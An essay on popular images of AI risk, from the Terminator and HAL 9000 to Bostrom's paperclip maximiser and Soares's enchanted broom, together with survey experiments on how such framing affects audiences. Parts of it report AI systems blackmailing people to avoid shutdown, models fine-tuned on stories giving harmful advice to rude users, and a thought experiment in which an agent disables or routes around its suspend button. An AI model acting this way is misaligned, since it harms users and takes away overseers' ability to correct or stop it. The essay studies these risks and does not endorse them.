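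Stories can affect an assistant even if they contain no AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones.

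If this holds for the much larger body of text in a model's initial training, the Terminator is unlikely to influence a chatbot. A more likely influence is HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a polite and capable assistant that turns on its crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it thinks this would endanger the mission. Tice and colleagues point out that models are also trained on technical papers about scheming and deceptive AI, so Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings could have the same effect as Cameron's films.

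### Whether "the AI does not hate you" still holds

These experiments show that models can take on a hostile character that nobody asked for, and that they sometimes do harm when it serves a goal. None of the experiments can show whether a model feels hatred, because they record answers, actions and patterns of internal activity, all of which a model could produce without feeling anything.

It is harder to tell whether a model in a particular case is playing a role or pursuing a goal. A model that has read many stories about AI resisting shutdown could write out the cold reasoning about goals as part of the role. In one of Anthropic's tests, changing the AI's name changed its behaviour, as we would expect if it were playing a character. Its behaviour also changed in another test when the threat and the clashing goal were removed, which fits a model responding to what it stands to gain. Both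 explanations are therefore probably partly right.

Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, describing a machine whose motives come entirely from its goal. That statement needs amending for models trained on human writing, which can behave as if they hated people. His later wording, that an AI doesn't need to hate you to hurt you, still applies to these models.

Whether the model is playing a character makes no difference to the person it blackmails, but it matters to the developer, who may be able to remove a hostile character with better training text or by blocking a pattern inside the model. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. The developer would have to correct the reward to prevent that.

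## What to show instead, and whether the picture matters

A faulty reward is hard to show in a picture, so people who object to the Terminator have looked for other images. Some compare humanity with animals, or with a civilisation waiting for a more advanced one to arrive. Others borrow from stories about wishes and orders that go wrong.

### Ants, gorillas and aliens

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses ants to illustrate how an AI could harm people through indifference. Most people don't hate ants, but if they build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, the ants lose their home. The example is close to Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms and easier to imagine. It leaves out that people, unlike ants, can influence what the builder wants, because they choose what kind of AI to build. People can also switch off a machine, at least for a while, so it might have a reason to act against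 them deliberately.

In his 2016 article for Scientific American, Russell imagines that gorillas accidentally created humans, and thinks the gorillas, now endangered, would probably regret it. Like FLI's tigers, gorillas are stronger than people, yet they lost control of their future to a smarter species without a war. But humans evolved with ambitions and appetites of their own, so readers may conclude that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, which is the idea Zador and LeCun argue against.

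In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls a 2013 talk in which he asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought the news would cause pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. In a later talk he presented the aliens' warning as an email, which receives the automatic reply that humanity is "currently out of the office". The joke works well as a complaint about complacency, but it doesn't explain why AI would be dangerous. It also suggests an invasion by outsiders with their own plans, though Russell himself points out that people have some say over AI.

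### Wishes, paperclips and an enchanted broom

Russell's article also mentions stories about a genie and three wishes, which often end with a third wish to undo the first two. They show that people can state what they want so badly that they regret getting exactly what they asked for. But the ending is too comforting, because the genie still takes orders after the first two wishes have gone wrong, while Russell's coffee robot would by then have disabled its off switch.

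Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a machine with the apparently harmless goal of getting as many paperclips as possible. The goal has no upper limit, so the machine never has enough. It starts by collecting paperclips, then makes itself smarter so that it can get more, and goes on to buy them, steal them and perhaps turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. According to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), Bostrom wanted to correct the assumption that a superintelligence would resemble a clever maths nerd, and would be dangerous mainly if a hostile organisation programmed it to conquer the world. But the paperclip goal is so silly that it invites LeCun's objection about "moronic objectives". Chen also describes the machine as lacking common sense, which makes it sound stupid even though it has outwitted everyone on Earth.

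As Bostrom's example of exactly 32 paperclips suggested, a goal with an upper limit can cause the same trouble. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with Mickey Mouse in Disney's *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then can't make it stop. Nate Soares, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this talk at Google and called the scene a much better picture than the Terminator. (A news article had once quoted him making fun of Terminator pictures, next to a Terminator picture.)

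Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and it tries to make its expected score as high as possible. If p is the probability that the cauldron is full, the expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it still has a reason to keep working after filling it, even though it can't score a second point.

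Suppose the broom is only 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket would raise that probability to 99.95%, the expected score would rise from 0.999 to 0.9995. The gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, because Mickey left the state of the floor out of the score. The broom will therefore keep pouring as long as more water raises the probability at all.

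In the film, Mickey attacks the broom with an axe, and the splinters grow into more brooms. Soares considers what would happen if Mickey had given the broom a suspend button instead. Mickey could change the score so that once somebody presses the button, the broom scores 1 for being suspended. The broom would then try to get the button pressed or prevent it from being pressed, depending on which made it easier to score. Mickey could remove this incentive by adjusting the scores so that the broom expected the same score whether or not anyone pressed the button. It would then leave the button alone, but it would also plan as if nobody would ever press it. It might approve an update that deleted the button's code, or build a helper that ignored the button. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that let people use the button, gave the system no reason to influence them, and gave it a reason to keep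 the button working.

The broom is the most useful of these pictures because it shows how a modest order can lead to a flood and why the flood is hard to stop. One weakness is that the sorcerer in the film comes home and stops the water, while people have no such rescuer. Another is that Soares's Mickey writes the broom's goal himself, whereas developers train modern AI systems and can't be sure what goals result. Soares discussed this second problem in the same talk, using evolution as his example. Evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, but humans came to value things like love and good food for their own sake, and they use birth control.

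### A machine that knows and doesn't care

Eight years later, Soares and Yudkowsky criticised a picture much like the cartoon broom. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject two ways of imagining AI, even when these support their conclusion that AI is likely to kill everyone.

One is to imagine it as human. They give the example of an AI that resents having worked hard without pay and takes revenge. A machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuitry behind human vengefulness, so they think nobody should assume such feelings without further argument. (Models trained on human writing can at least act vengefully, as the fine-tuning experiments found, so there is now some further argument to consider.)

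The other is to imagine a "mere machine" that carries on blindly, like a runaway lawn mower, and wipes out humanity without knowing that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Russell replied to Brooks, that a capable enough AI would know exactly what its operators meant. They worry that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know".

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second mistake with Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, who declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue found the move by searching huge numbers of positions, without any passion for chess. Kasparov won that match and lost the next one, in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be unfamiliar in the same way. They think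 its training would leave it with strange goals of its own, and that it would kill people as a side effect or as a step towards those goals.

That is hard to draw. The broom in Soares's talk is clever enough to foresee its own shutdown, so the criticism doesn't refute his argument, but most people will remember the mindless broom in the cartoon. The dam is closer to what he and Yudkowsky now describe, because its builders can know that the water will drown the ants.

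### Whether to accept the comparison

Piper thought films like *Terminator* made the concern sound ridiculous and proposed the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. skluug replied in a later post that a threat to humanity's existence looks much more like *Terminator* than like a tobacco company, and that listeners might not be able to tell whether resembling Philip Morris was a big deal.

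skluug thinks many people deny the likeness mainly because they are afraid of sounding crazy, and calls this "fundamentally dishonest". It may also fail. People find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, which is what the speaker is about to warn them about. If the speaker first denies any resemblance and then describes machines exterminating humanity, listeners may suspect that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something.

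One reader replied on the forum that most messages reach busy people who quickly decide whether an idea deserves their attention. This reader thought the Terminator comparison was most likely to put off machine learning engineers and policy officials, because their jobs reward practical thinking and they might suspect that the speaker got the worry from a film. Another reader, who often explains AI risk, had found that the comparison made the danger feel more real and that listeners easily set aside the time travel. skluug later conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of judgement.

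skluug also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how fiction can help a cause. After a comet struck Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made a splash, and work on detecting asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this with other risks, as skluug acknowledges. The asteroid films also followed a real collision that had been in the news, so it is hard to know how much they contributed.

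Yglesias makes a more practical case in Slow Boring. Most people will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but they have heard of *Terminator*. He suggests that a safety researcher who hears "Like the Terminator?" at a party should answer "Basically!", and then explain that the worry is about Skynet rather than the androids. He also notes that AI researchers who dismiss the risk complain that the films spread fear, and he takes this as a sign that the films would help people who want the risk taken seriously. Their complaints show only what those researchers believe about audiences. Yglesias is also unsure how much public awareness matters.

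Engineers may need something else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with a background in AI, most of them academics. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so the percentages are rough. Field also cites an interviewer who spoke to around 100 AI experts and concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by their colleagues to philosophical arguments. If so, neither the Terminator nor the ants would be a good way to start with them.

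### What experiments on audiences have found

Nobody seems to have tested the Terminator picture against any of its replacements. An experimenter could print the same article with a picture of a metal skeleton, a picture of an enchanted broom or no picture, then ask readers how serious the risk is and what causes it. Existing experiments test related things, such as scary words, descriptions of machines and warnings of catastrophe.

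The closest study, published in 2018 by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, is about public opinion on autonomous weapons. As they describe it in Good Authority, a politics site, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they already had the films in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase changed people's answers.

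Across the whole sample, neither the phrase nor the order of the questions increased opposition to the weapons. Carpenter's earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, described in Duck of Minerva, also found no increase in opposition from the phrase. In the 2018 study, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Their greater opposition overall might have other causes, because Young and Carpenter couldn't control how much science fiction people had seen. The result also may not carry over to AI that needs no body, since these weapons really are armed robots.

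Describing AI in human terms also seems to have little effect on readers' opinions in the short run. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans who had read articles about AI. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the results were averaged over two kinds of AI system, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on twelve of the thirteen measures of opinion and was inconclusive on the other.

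Another 97 of those participants read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if their view of AI's effect on society had shifted as if it hadn't. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is the danger Russell and Bostrom have in mind. Hou and colleagues tested only a single reading, so years of exposure to human-like language or robot pictures could still have an effect.

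FLI thinks the press puts too much emphasis on consciousness. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants to test whether consciousness is what frightens people. They described an imaginary assistant called Corion. In one description, Corion notices a cool breeze, turns itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In another, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. When tested separately, independence and feeling each raised the perceived harmfulness of AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Across all the experiments, independence raised the sense of threat more, and feeling had an inconsistent effect. People who read that Corion had feelings also thought it was much more independent. A headline about conscious machines might therefore frighten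 readers partly because they assume a conscious machine would act on its own.

The press still refers to the film. The news release *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) reports a University of Essex study in which people blamed a robot more for the same deaths when the researchers described it as more advanced. The study was not about the films.

Arguments can change minds without the Terminator, at least among people willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion where Soares presented the case in his book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little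 about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are not typical. Soares was also the speaker as well as an author of the study.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) contradicts some critics' fear that talk of extinction will distract people from harms that AI already causes. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK, and concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings.

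Getting people to act is harder. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. A campaigner who replaced the Terminator with another image of existential risk would still be using the least effective theme in that test.
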